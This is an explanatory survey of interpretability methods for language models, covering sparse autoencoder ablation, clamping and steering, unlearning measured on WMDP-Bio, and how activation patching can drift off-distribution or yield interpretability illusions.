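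The side effect of replacing activations with SAE reconstructions can be much larger than the effect of the ablation being studied. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, replaced activations in Gemma-2-2B with the reconstructions of a public SAE. This raised the loss on web text by 0.86 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated single features of their own SAEs on the same model. Even for the 50 most important features, ablating one raised the loss by only 0.016 nats on average.

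Delisle and Tan also used reconstructions without the error, but they compared the ablated reconstruction with the intact one instead of with the original model. This cancels out the damage that leaving out the error does to both. The comparison still measures the feature's effect in a model that the SAE has already disturbed, and that effect may differ in the original model.

Adding the error back is usually the cleaner choice, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does so in two of its tests of selective change. It leaves the error out of its version of RAVEL, the patching benchmark described earlier, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The score probably fell because the error still contains information about the original city, which interferes with a patch meant to replace that city with another.

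A more accurate SAE doesn't necessarily cause fewer side effects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs for the same layer of a Gemma model. Neither their reconstruction error nor their number of active features consistently predicted how much usefulness the model lost for a given gain in safety.

### Features that do not match their labels

Feature labels usually come from a language model that reads texts on which the feature is active, so they may not describe what happens when someone changes the feature. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee could represent beans in general, including coffee beans, so strengthening it only sometimes produced mentions of coffee.

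Training can also divide a concept between features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent the word "pig" with a "pig" feature alone, without also activating a "mammal" feature. Because training rewards using few features, the SAE may learn one feature for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Ablating the "mammal" feature then doesn't change how the model represents pigs, while ablating the "pig" feature probably also removes the information that a pig is a mammal.

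### Clamping a feature to a negative value

Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

Ablation is the case c = 0. In the earlier example, the second feature has a value of 3, so clamping it to −20 shifts the activation by −23 along the feature's direction and gives (4, −20, 1). In most SAEs, a feature's value is always zero or positive, so a negative clamp goes beyond removing the feature and moves the activation to a point that the SAE would never use that feature to represent.

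Farrell and colleagues needed such a push to make a model "unlearn" dangerous biology. They tested this on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For Gemma-2B-it, an earlier and similarly small model, this left 172 questions.

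One feature in that model was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with a probability above 0.99, and ablating the feature made no noticeable difference. The probability began to fall when the feature was clamped to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose a particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went below −30.

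The model became confident in another answer, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge might be expected to become uncertain. It still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 orders. Farrell and colleagues also clamped other features that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect, and some changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere.

Clamping 10 to 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B-it removed more knowledge but had larger side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but raised the loss on web text less.

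RMU also made Gemma-2B-it choose option A on 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent, so some of the model's apparent forgetting may reflect a change in how it answers rather than lost knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the features' directions mattered by keeping the biology features as detectors but pushing activations along the directions of other, randomly chosen features. This caused much less forgetting and a higher loss in Gemma-2-2B-it, so the original directions mattered in that model, but the random directions worked just as well in Gemma-2B-it. The features in Gemma-2B-it may only have identified biology questions, while general disruption caused the wrong answers.

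### Clamping only on relevant inputs

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate to this method and called the result Dynamic SAE Guardrails. The gate computes the share of tokens in a prompt on which at least one of the selected features is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the selected features on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text, so the method still clamps the features on about 5 percent of such passages.

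The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B-it. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy that kept at least 99 percent of MMLU accuracy. The first four methods change the model's weights. The unmodified model scores 100 on both tests because the tests include only questions it answers correctly in every order of the answer choices. Guessing would score 25. MT-Bench scores open-ended replies out of 10.

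| Method | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.4 | 99.4 | 7.44 |
| NPO | 98.0 | 99.4 | 7.29 |
| SSD | 99.4 | 99.7 | 7.24 |
| SCRUB | 95.0 | 99.4 | 6.09 |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |
| Unmodified model | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |

Besides adding the gate, Muhamed and colleagues improved the results by choosing features according to the average square of their values instead of how often they were active. With ungated clamping, this change alone lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by about 8 percent. The gate mattered most for clamps stronger than −100, which lowered MMLU accuracy without it. The apparent gain on MT-Bench is probably noise, because scores varied between runs and the gate should stay closed on most of those prompts.

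The MMLU figure is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks. The test had 305 questions, so the limit allowed only three mistakes, and two mistakes are compatible with a true loss of up to about 2.4 percent. The test also included only questions that the model answers correctly in every order, which selects its most secure knowledge, probably the hardest to damage. Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they report.

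The choice of subjects matters even more. Both SAE studies measured MMLU accuracy on American history, geography, computer science and human aging. Neither included harmless biology questions, which seem the most likely to suffer. Human aging is the nearest subject, and both SAE methods made all their mistakes there, although there were only two or three. When Muhamed and colleagues removed knowledge of cybersecurity instead, they again left out the nearest subject by replacing computer science with biology.

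In a second test, with topics that were closer together, Muhamed and colleagues trained the model on BBC news articles, then tried to make it forget some of them and remember the rest. Its knowledge score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on the articles to forget, but only from 26.8 to 25.7 on the others. RMU barely changed either score. The gate can evidently separate similar texts, at least when someone supplies examples of both kinds. The model could still reproduce some of the forgotten text word for word, as its score for doing so fell only from 21.2 to 11.8.

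### SAEBench's tests of selective change

Karvonen and colleagues turned the ungated method into a standard test. For each SAE, they try 16 combinations of feature choice and clamp strength, discard those with MMLU accuracy of 99 percent or less, and report the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. The score therefore also doesn't measure whether the model has lost knowledge of harmless biology.

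A second test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They then ablate the 20 SAE features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

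where A is accuracy and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on profession. If accuracy is 60 percent before the ablation, 72 percent after it and 90 percent for the ideal classifier, the score is 12/30 = 0.4. If the ablation also removes information about profession, accuracy can fall to 54 percent, for a score of −0.2.

Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several classes. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of five professions, ablate the features most important to one of them, and measure the accuracy of all five probes. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted profession minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and the others' by 5, the score is 0.25. Drops of 45 and 20 points give the same score, so the two drops are worth reporting separately.

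These last two tests measure what an ablation removes from the activation. They don't run the rest of the language model, so they can't detect whether later layers compensate for the ablation or are disrupted by it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 13 SAEs and reported low scores on three benchmarks. Nine of the SAEs scored below zero on spurious correlation removal, meaning that ablating their gender features made the classifier worse. Scores ranged from −0.48 to 0.21 on that benchmark and from 0.17 to 0.25 on targeted probe perturbation. All 13 scored about 0.49 on RAVEL, roughly what a patch that changes nothing would score. Training on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million did not clearly improve any of the three scores. These SAEs activated about 270 to 400 features per token, more than the usual 20 to 200, and sparser ones may behave differently.

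Karvonen and colleagues note that simple baselines outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. On RAVEL, a supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87. However, when a probe could use only one number, an SAE feature identified a concept more accurately than a single number from the residual stream.

How selectively an ablation works also depends on the SAE's design. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on most of the tests of selective change at ordinary levels of sparsity, though their reconstructions were slightly worse. With most other designs, ablation was less effective at removing spurious correlations when the dictionary was larger. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits each concept across more features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept.

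### Why the most important features may be artefacts

Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when they ablate each one. Delisle and Tan found that this ranking can mainly reflect how the SAE happened to represent one very large signal. In many models, a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first token, so a single direction can account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in a middle layer.

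An SAE can reconstruct this signal in many ways. Suppose the activation is (100, 0), where the first entry is the dominant direction. The SAE could use a single feature along (1, 0), or two features, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 100. The two features also sum to (100, 0) because their second entries cancel. But ablating the second feature leaves (50, 87), so the second entry rises from 0 to 87. This damage comes from breaking the cancellation, so it is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

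To test this explanation in real models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction. In the example, this gives (100, 87). In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing that part alone reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average rise in loss for the 50 most important features.

These features also depended on the random starting point of training. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Features aligned with the dominant direction made up 2.3 percent of the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan excluded them from the ranking, the average effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, and 77.5 percent of the new top 50 recurred across runs.

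A large ablation effect therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model uses the feature, since the loss may rise only because the activation has become abnormal. Adding the reconstruction error back wouldn't solve this, because the researcher still subtracts the same vector, aᵢdᵢ. The replacement value can matter, however. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's value with another of its positive values, and only where the feature was active, 83 percent of the top 50 recurred. The same change helped much less in Pythia-1.4B, where 27.5 percent recurred.

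The choice of ranking also affected a test of selective control. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and patched them to switch a verb between "is" and "are". The patch had to work when the subject of the source sentence changed, and do nothing when only another noun changed. With the original rankings, the patch never passed this test in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the aligned features excluded, it passed in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases, respectively.

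The problem doesn't affect every model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about 90 percent of the top features recurred without any correction, and the success rate for verbs in Gemma-2-2B was 64 to 65 percent with either ranking. The unlearning results above are therefore probably less affected. Delisle and Tan also trained their SAEs on only 5 million tokens, far fewer than most public SAEs are trained on.

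The same dominant direction can make a reconstruction look better than it is. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance in activations but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### What strengthening a feature costs

Researchers also clamp features to high values to steer a model. In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues tested this on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, with ten simple topics such as yoga and snow. They set the topic's feature to a multiple of the largest feature value on that token, and counted a success if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A judge model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

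When the edits were strong, the text became repetitive, and one continuation about a favourite museum turned into "a sequence that is a sequence that is a sequence". Methods that push directly towards chosen words in the model's vocabulary succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time while keeping coherence within a point of normal. SAE features did worse, and prompting did better than all of these methods. Part of the SAEs' disadvantage may come from reconstruction error, which Bhalla and colleagues didn't add back, so even their weakest SAE edits changed the activation noticeably.

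Later comparisons with simple baselines have given mixed results. SAE features did poorly in AxBench, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform such baselines. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) reports that an SAE whose features can take negative values matched or beat difference in means.

Strengthening a feature can also harm abilities that seem unrelated to its label. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made models more resistant to attacks by amplifying refusal features, but scores on several benchmarks fell, even on safe inputs. According to O'Brien's poster, the models had not refused any benchmark questions, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the drop.

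Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured such losses in two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It chooses several SAE features based on a written request and sets their values. The 14 requests included being funny, concise or empathetic. The models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, and a judge model scored the replies for behaviour and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5.

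| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger. The loss varied widely between requests. In the smaller model, accuracy was 61 percent when Auto Steer made replies concise, 32 percent when it made them humorous, and 25 percent, no better than guessing, when it made them educational. Some of these losses may be due to formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag.

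They tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept more accuracy for a similar change in behaviour. They also didn't try random features at the same strength, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the chosen features rather than from the strength alone. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* now carries a note that the company has retired its SAE demo and programming interface.

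## How far do patched activations leave the model's normal range?

Patching inserts values from a real run of the model, unlike clamping a feature to an extreme value. If a patch replaces the whole activation, the new activation is normal for that layer, although it may not fit the rest of the run. A patch that replaces only part of an activation mixes values from two runs, and the model may never produce that mixture by itself.

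### Two normal activations can make an abnormal one

Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple shape. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge of the disc. Patching the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin.

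The proof shows only that some pairs of activations have this problem. If a researcher picks both points at random from the disc, the patched point falls outside it about 9 percent of the time. The problem is much more common when the two numbers are closely related. If every ordinary activation lies on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), patching one number always moves the point off the line unless the two activations are identical.

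The argument fails when any value of one number can occur with any value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without gaps or dents), only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. A square standing on its corner doesn't, because it can contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). For DAS, the box would have to line up with the axes that DAS learns.

This condition is hard to meet because the things a model represents are rarely independent. A city's country and its language usually go together, so a patch that changes Paris's country to Japan but leaves its language as French creates an unusual combination even if the patch works perfectly. Researchers sometimes want to test such combinations.

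### Measured divergence in three methods

Grant and colleagues used three methods to look for divergence in Llama-based models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They added the average difference between two conditions (mean-difference patching), replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, and repeated an existing experiment with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many directions to patch.

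To compare the altered activations with ordinary ones, they used the earth mover's distance (EMD). It matches the two groups in the cheapest possible way and takes the average distance between partners:

EMD = min (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖

Here ĥⱼ is the altered activation matched with the ordinary activation hᵢ, N is the number of pairs, and the minimum is over all ways of matching them. Suppose the ordinary values are 0 and 4, and an intervention turns them into 5 and 1. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, so the EMD is 1, although the values moved by 5 and 3. An intervention that swapped 0 and 4 would have an EMD of zero. EMD therefore measures whether the altered activations look normal as a group, not how far each one moved.

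Two samples of ordinary activations also differ somewhat, so the distance needs a baseline. Grant and colleagues matched each altered activation with an ordinary one that the intervention should have imitated, such as one from a prompt in which the patched variable really had the new value. Their baseline is the EMD between the original sample and these ordinary activations. All three methods produced EMDs above this baseline.

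This is good evidence that divergence is common, but it doesn't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong. EMD can also be hard to interpret. For mean-difference patching, the layers with the lowest EMD were not necessarily those where the altered activations looked most normal on a two-dimensional plot. Because EMD is an average, it can stay low even when a few activations are extremely abnormal.

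### Scoring one activation

A researcher who wants to know whether a particular patch is abnormal needs a score for a single activation. The simplest is the distance to its nearest neighbour in a reference set of ordinary activations:

D = minᵢ ‖ĥ − hᵢ‖

This score treats all directions alike, so a shift of length 1 counts the same whether ordinary activations often vary that way or never do. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

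D = √[(ĥ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ĥ − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have D ≈ 1.05. Patching the first number of (1, 1) into (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which has D ≈ 3.16. All three points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the patched point has a higher D because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs.

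A suitable threshold for D depends on how many dimensions the activations have. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for interpreting reward models, which score the replies of other models during training. By default, the library flags a patched activation if D exceeds 2. If ordinary activations follow a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 14 percent of them in two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the average of D² is 4,096, so a typical ordinary activation has D ≈ 64 and the rule would flag almost all of them. It seems better to set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of ordinary activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

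Estimating Σ is also difficult, because the estimate can be inverted only if there are more reference activations than numbers in each activation. Liu and Chen avoid this by computing the distance in the 200 directions with the most variation, then adding a term for whatever lies outside them. Even with a good estimate, the Mahalanobis distance assumes that the activations form a single cluster. If they form two, a point halfway between the clusters can have D = 0 although no ordinary activation is near it.

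The local-PCA residual allows for clusters and curved shapes. The researcher takes an ordinary activation hᵢ, finds its nearest neighbours (Liu and Chen use 30), and fits a flat surface that captures 95 percent of their variance. If Pᵢ projects onto the directions of this surface, the score is

D = minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(ĥ − hᵢ)‖

Suppose a model's normal activations lie on the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). A patched activation at (1, −1) has a residual of 1.41. One at (5, 5) has a residual of zero because it lies on an extension of the line, even though its nearest neighbour is 5.66 away. The residual can therefore be small when an intervention pushes activations too far in a normal direction, as strong steering may do, so it makes sense to report the nearest-neighbour distance as well.

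None of these scores measures whether later layers respond to the abnormal part of an activation, and Liu and Chen found that they don't reliably detect patches that work through the wrong mechanism.

### When is divergence harmless?

Grant and colleagues extend their example of divergence that the next layer multiplies by zero to all the later computation, which they write as a function ψ. A change v lies in the behavioural null space for a set X of activations if

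ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Suppose an activation represents two variables, a and b, and later layers use only the sign of b. On ordinary inputs, b is about 1 when a is low and about 3 when a is high. If a researcher patches b = 1 into a run where a is high, a distance score may flag the new combination. But b is still positive, so the output stays the same, and the divergence doesn't undermine the claim that later layers read b from this direction.

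Grant and colleagues turn the definition into an approximate test. The researcher projects the patched activation onto a flat surface fitted to nearby ordinary activations of the intended class, and calls the remainder v. The researcher then adds v to many ordinary activations and records the largest change in the output. If that change is below a chosen tolerance, the test classifies the divergence as harmless.

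Nadaf's library uses a cruder rule, which labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score between the two replies, and pernicious otherwise. But patching an important component should have a large effect, so the rule would label a successful patch pernicious even if the abnormal part of the activation did nothing. Testing v separately avoids this problem.

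### When does it mislead?

Divergence can mislead even when it activates no silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and chooses a class according to the sign of y. On every ordinary input, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter.

| Activation | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
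| Source run | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Target with h₂ from source | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The patch changes y from the target's value to the source's by breaking the balance between h₁ and h₂, but a researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that h₂ carries the class. Checking the range of each number separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, because h₂ = 3 is an ordinary value and only its combination with h₁ = 1 is new. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

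Whether this divergence matters depends on the claim. The patch shows that changing h₂ can flip the output, but not that the network uses h₂ to choose between classes on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless divergences could suit every claim. A researcher might even deliberately push an activation in an unused direction to check that later layers ignore the change.

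Divergence can also change behaviour that the test doesn't cover, as when the circuit described at the start switched to class C at higher values of its context signal. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They advise researchers to report any divergence outside the null space and to repeat the intervention in different contexts, although testing every possible context is infeasible.

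Projecting the altered activation back into the normal range can help diagnose the problem, but the result needs careful interpretation. In the same circuit, the two ordinary A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Projecting the altered B input onto the line between them gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The hidden unit becomes inactive and the circuit no longer outputs A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused the original result. However, this midpoint isn't a normal activation either. It lies between two ordinary A inputs, but the circuit never receives it as an ordinary input and doesn't classify it as A.

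### Training a patch to stay close to normal

Ordinary DAS rewards a patch only for producing the right output. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which also rewards it for producing a normal activation. For each patch, they look for ordinary inputs on which the variables already have the values that the patch should create. The average activation on those inputs, h_CL, serves as a target:

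L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total loss is L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets how much closeness to the target matters.

In the Boundless DAS experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the EMD without lowering accuracy, the share of patches that led to the predicted answer, so some of the divergence was unnecessary, at least in this case. Few inputs in the dataset had exactly the right values, so Grant and colleagues generated one that did for each patch. That would be impossible for a combination of values that no ordinary input has. An average can also be a poor target, as the midpoint in the circuit shows.

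They then tried a version of the loss that applies only to the patched directions and doesn't reward the right output. On a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes, the EMD along the two relevant directions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.9 percent instead of 99.7.

The benefit was larger when they learned the directions on four classes and tested them on four others with different spacing. In that test, the CL loss did better than the ordinary one. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 points lower for each 0.1 increase in EMD, and EMD explained 73 percent of the variance in that accuracy. But the runs used different losses, so the choice of loss may have affected EMD and accuracy separately.

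The CL loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence along the directions it covers. Grant and colleagues stress that a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

### Noise or swapped words?

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from an intact run into a run on a corrupted prompt to see which ones restore the answer. If the corrupted prompt is unnatural, that whole run can be off-distribution even before any patching.

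*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the GPT-2 Small heads that copy the correct name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average when the prompt was intact. Swapping the names kept the same attention pattern but moved it to the other name. Adding noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise therefore disrupted how the heads work as well as removing the information they needed.

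This changed the result of patching. Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads, an earlier group that normally directs the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Restoring them recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is complete recovery, so a researcher who used noise would have judged these heads about half as important.

The choice between noise and swapped words also affected a well-known finding that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its early-middle MLP layers. The peak in those layers was two to five times higher with noise. But swapping words gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks, so noise doesn't always exaggerate such peaks.

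Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, and adding noise only when no similar token is available. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and describe their evidence that noise causes off-distribution behaviour as tentative. The results also depend on which words are swapped. Changing only the repeated name missed most of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the first two names revealed all three in nearly every variant of the experiment.

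### Interaction effects

Swapped words keep both runs normal, but a patch still puts a component from one run among components from another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study what this does to the measured effect. Let m be a component's activation in the intact run and b everything that bypasses it, and let m′ and b′ be their values in the corrupted run. The output Y depends on both. A researcher can measure the component's importance in two ways:

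removal = Y(m, b) − Y(m′, b)

restoration = Y(m, b′) − Y(m′, b′)

Removal patches the corrupted value into the intact run, and restoration patches the intact value into the corrupted run. The interaction effect is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. It measures how far the component's influence depends on the rest of the model.

Suppose Y = m × b, where m is the component's activation, with m = b = 1 in the intact run and m′ = b′ = 0 in the corrupted run. Removal, which replaces m with m′ in the intact run, lowers Y by 1 and makes the component look essential. Restoration, which replaces m′ with m in the corrupted run, leaves Y unchanged and makes it look useless. If the corrupted prompt is more similar to the intact one, so that m′ = b′ = 0.5, removal lowers Y by 0.5 and restoration raises it by 0.25. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, falls from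 1 to 0.25.

In general,

|interaction| ≤ ‖m − m′‖ · ‖b − b′‖ · C

where C is the maximum curvature of the later computation in the region between the runs. If the later computation is linear there, the interaction is zero at any distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 Small gradually from the intact to the corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The distance here is between the two runs, so large interactions can occur even when both activations are completely normal.

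The similarity of the prompts also affected how closely the rankings of heads by removal and by restoration agreed. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed in one singular or plural word. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names, but 0.509 when they replaced all the names with unrelated ones. In GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 Small with unrelated names, restoring the main name-copying head raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29, so the head ranked first by restoration but twelfth by removal.

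But a more similar prompt isn't always better. Some heads in the IOI circuit, including its four induction heads, help detect that a name occurs twice. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so these heads still have a repetition to detect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by removal, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 with swapped names. With unrelated names, which removed the repetition, one of the four ranked second. Researchers who need to find such heads may have to accept larger interactions, and can measure those interactions by patching in both directions.

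Interactions also make it unsafe to add up the effects of separate patches. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68.

Patching one component at a time can't show whether two particular components interact. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A also changes B's output, while patching B leaves A at its original value, so neither experiment shows what B would contribute if A were different and B's output stayed fixed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) adds the two missing runs, both with A at its new value. B has its original output in one run and its patched output in the other.

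Kadu and colleagues tried this on one connection in the IOI circuit, from an S-Inhibition head to a name-copying head. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the name-copying head's effect by only 2.6 percent of its typical size. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small interaction. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because those are between one head and the rest of the model.

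## Can a patch give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

A patch can change a model's answer exactly as predicted even if the model never uses the patched direction on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, with −1 for "he" and 1 for "she", but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it is zero on every real input. A researcher patches from a source run at (1, 0) into a target run at (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The source has a value of 0.71 along v and the target has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1):

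(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now nonzero, which changes the answer. Simpler patches don't change it. Copying the first coordinate, or both, gives (1, 0), which later layers treat just like (−1, 0). Copying only the second replaces a zero with a zero. The diagonal patch works because the difference in the first coordinate determines how far the activation moves along the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

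Their toy network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. Without a patch, the second coordinate is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third. Patching from x = 1 into x = −1 along the diagonal of the first two coordinates gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Patching the third coordinate would also give 1, but the diagonal patch leaves that coordinate unchanged.

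### The illusion in GPT-2

The hidden layer of an MLP block is a likely place for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, this layer has 3,072 neurons, and the block's last matrix maps their activations to 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on the output, though many of them still vary with the input. The matrix can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including directions that the block does not change on a given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find the illusion in nearly every MLP block between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

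Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), where the S-Inhibition heads output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-copying heads use that signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this block's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after the block, then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

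| Patch | MLP block: difference removed | MLP block: answers switched | Residual stream: difference removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |

In the MLP block, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, but removing the part of that direction that can't reach the output eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, every direction is connected to at least one later component, so the test there was to remove the part of the patched direction that the three main name-copying heads don't read. That direction kept most of its effect.

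The names and sentence templates in the test were new, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the result. DAS also found a direction with an even stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices. Whether such a direction exists therefore seems to depend more on where the block is in the network than on what the block has learned.

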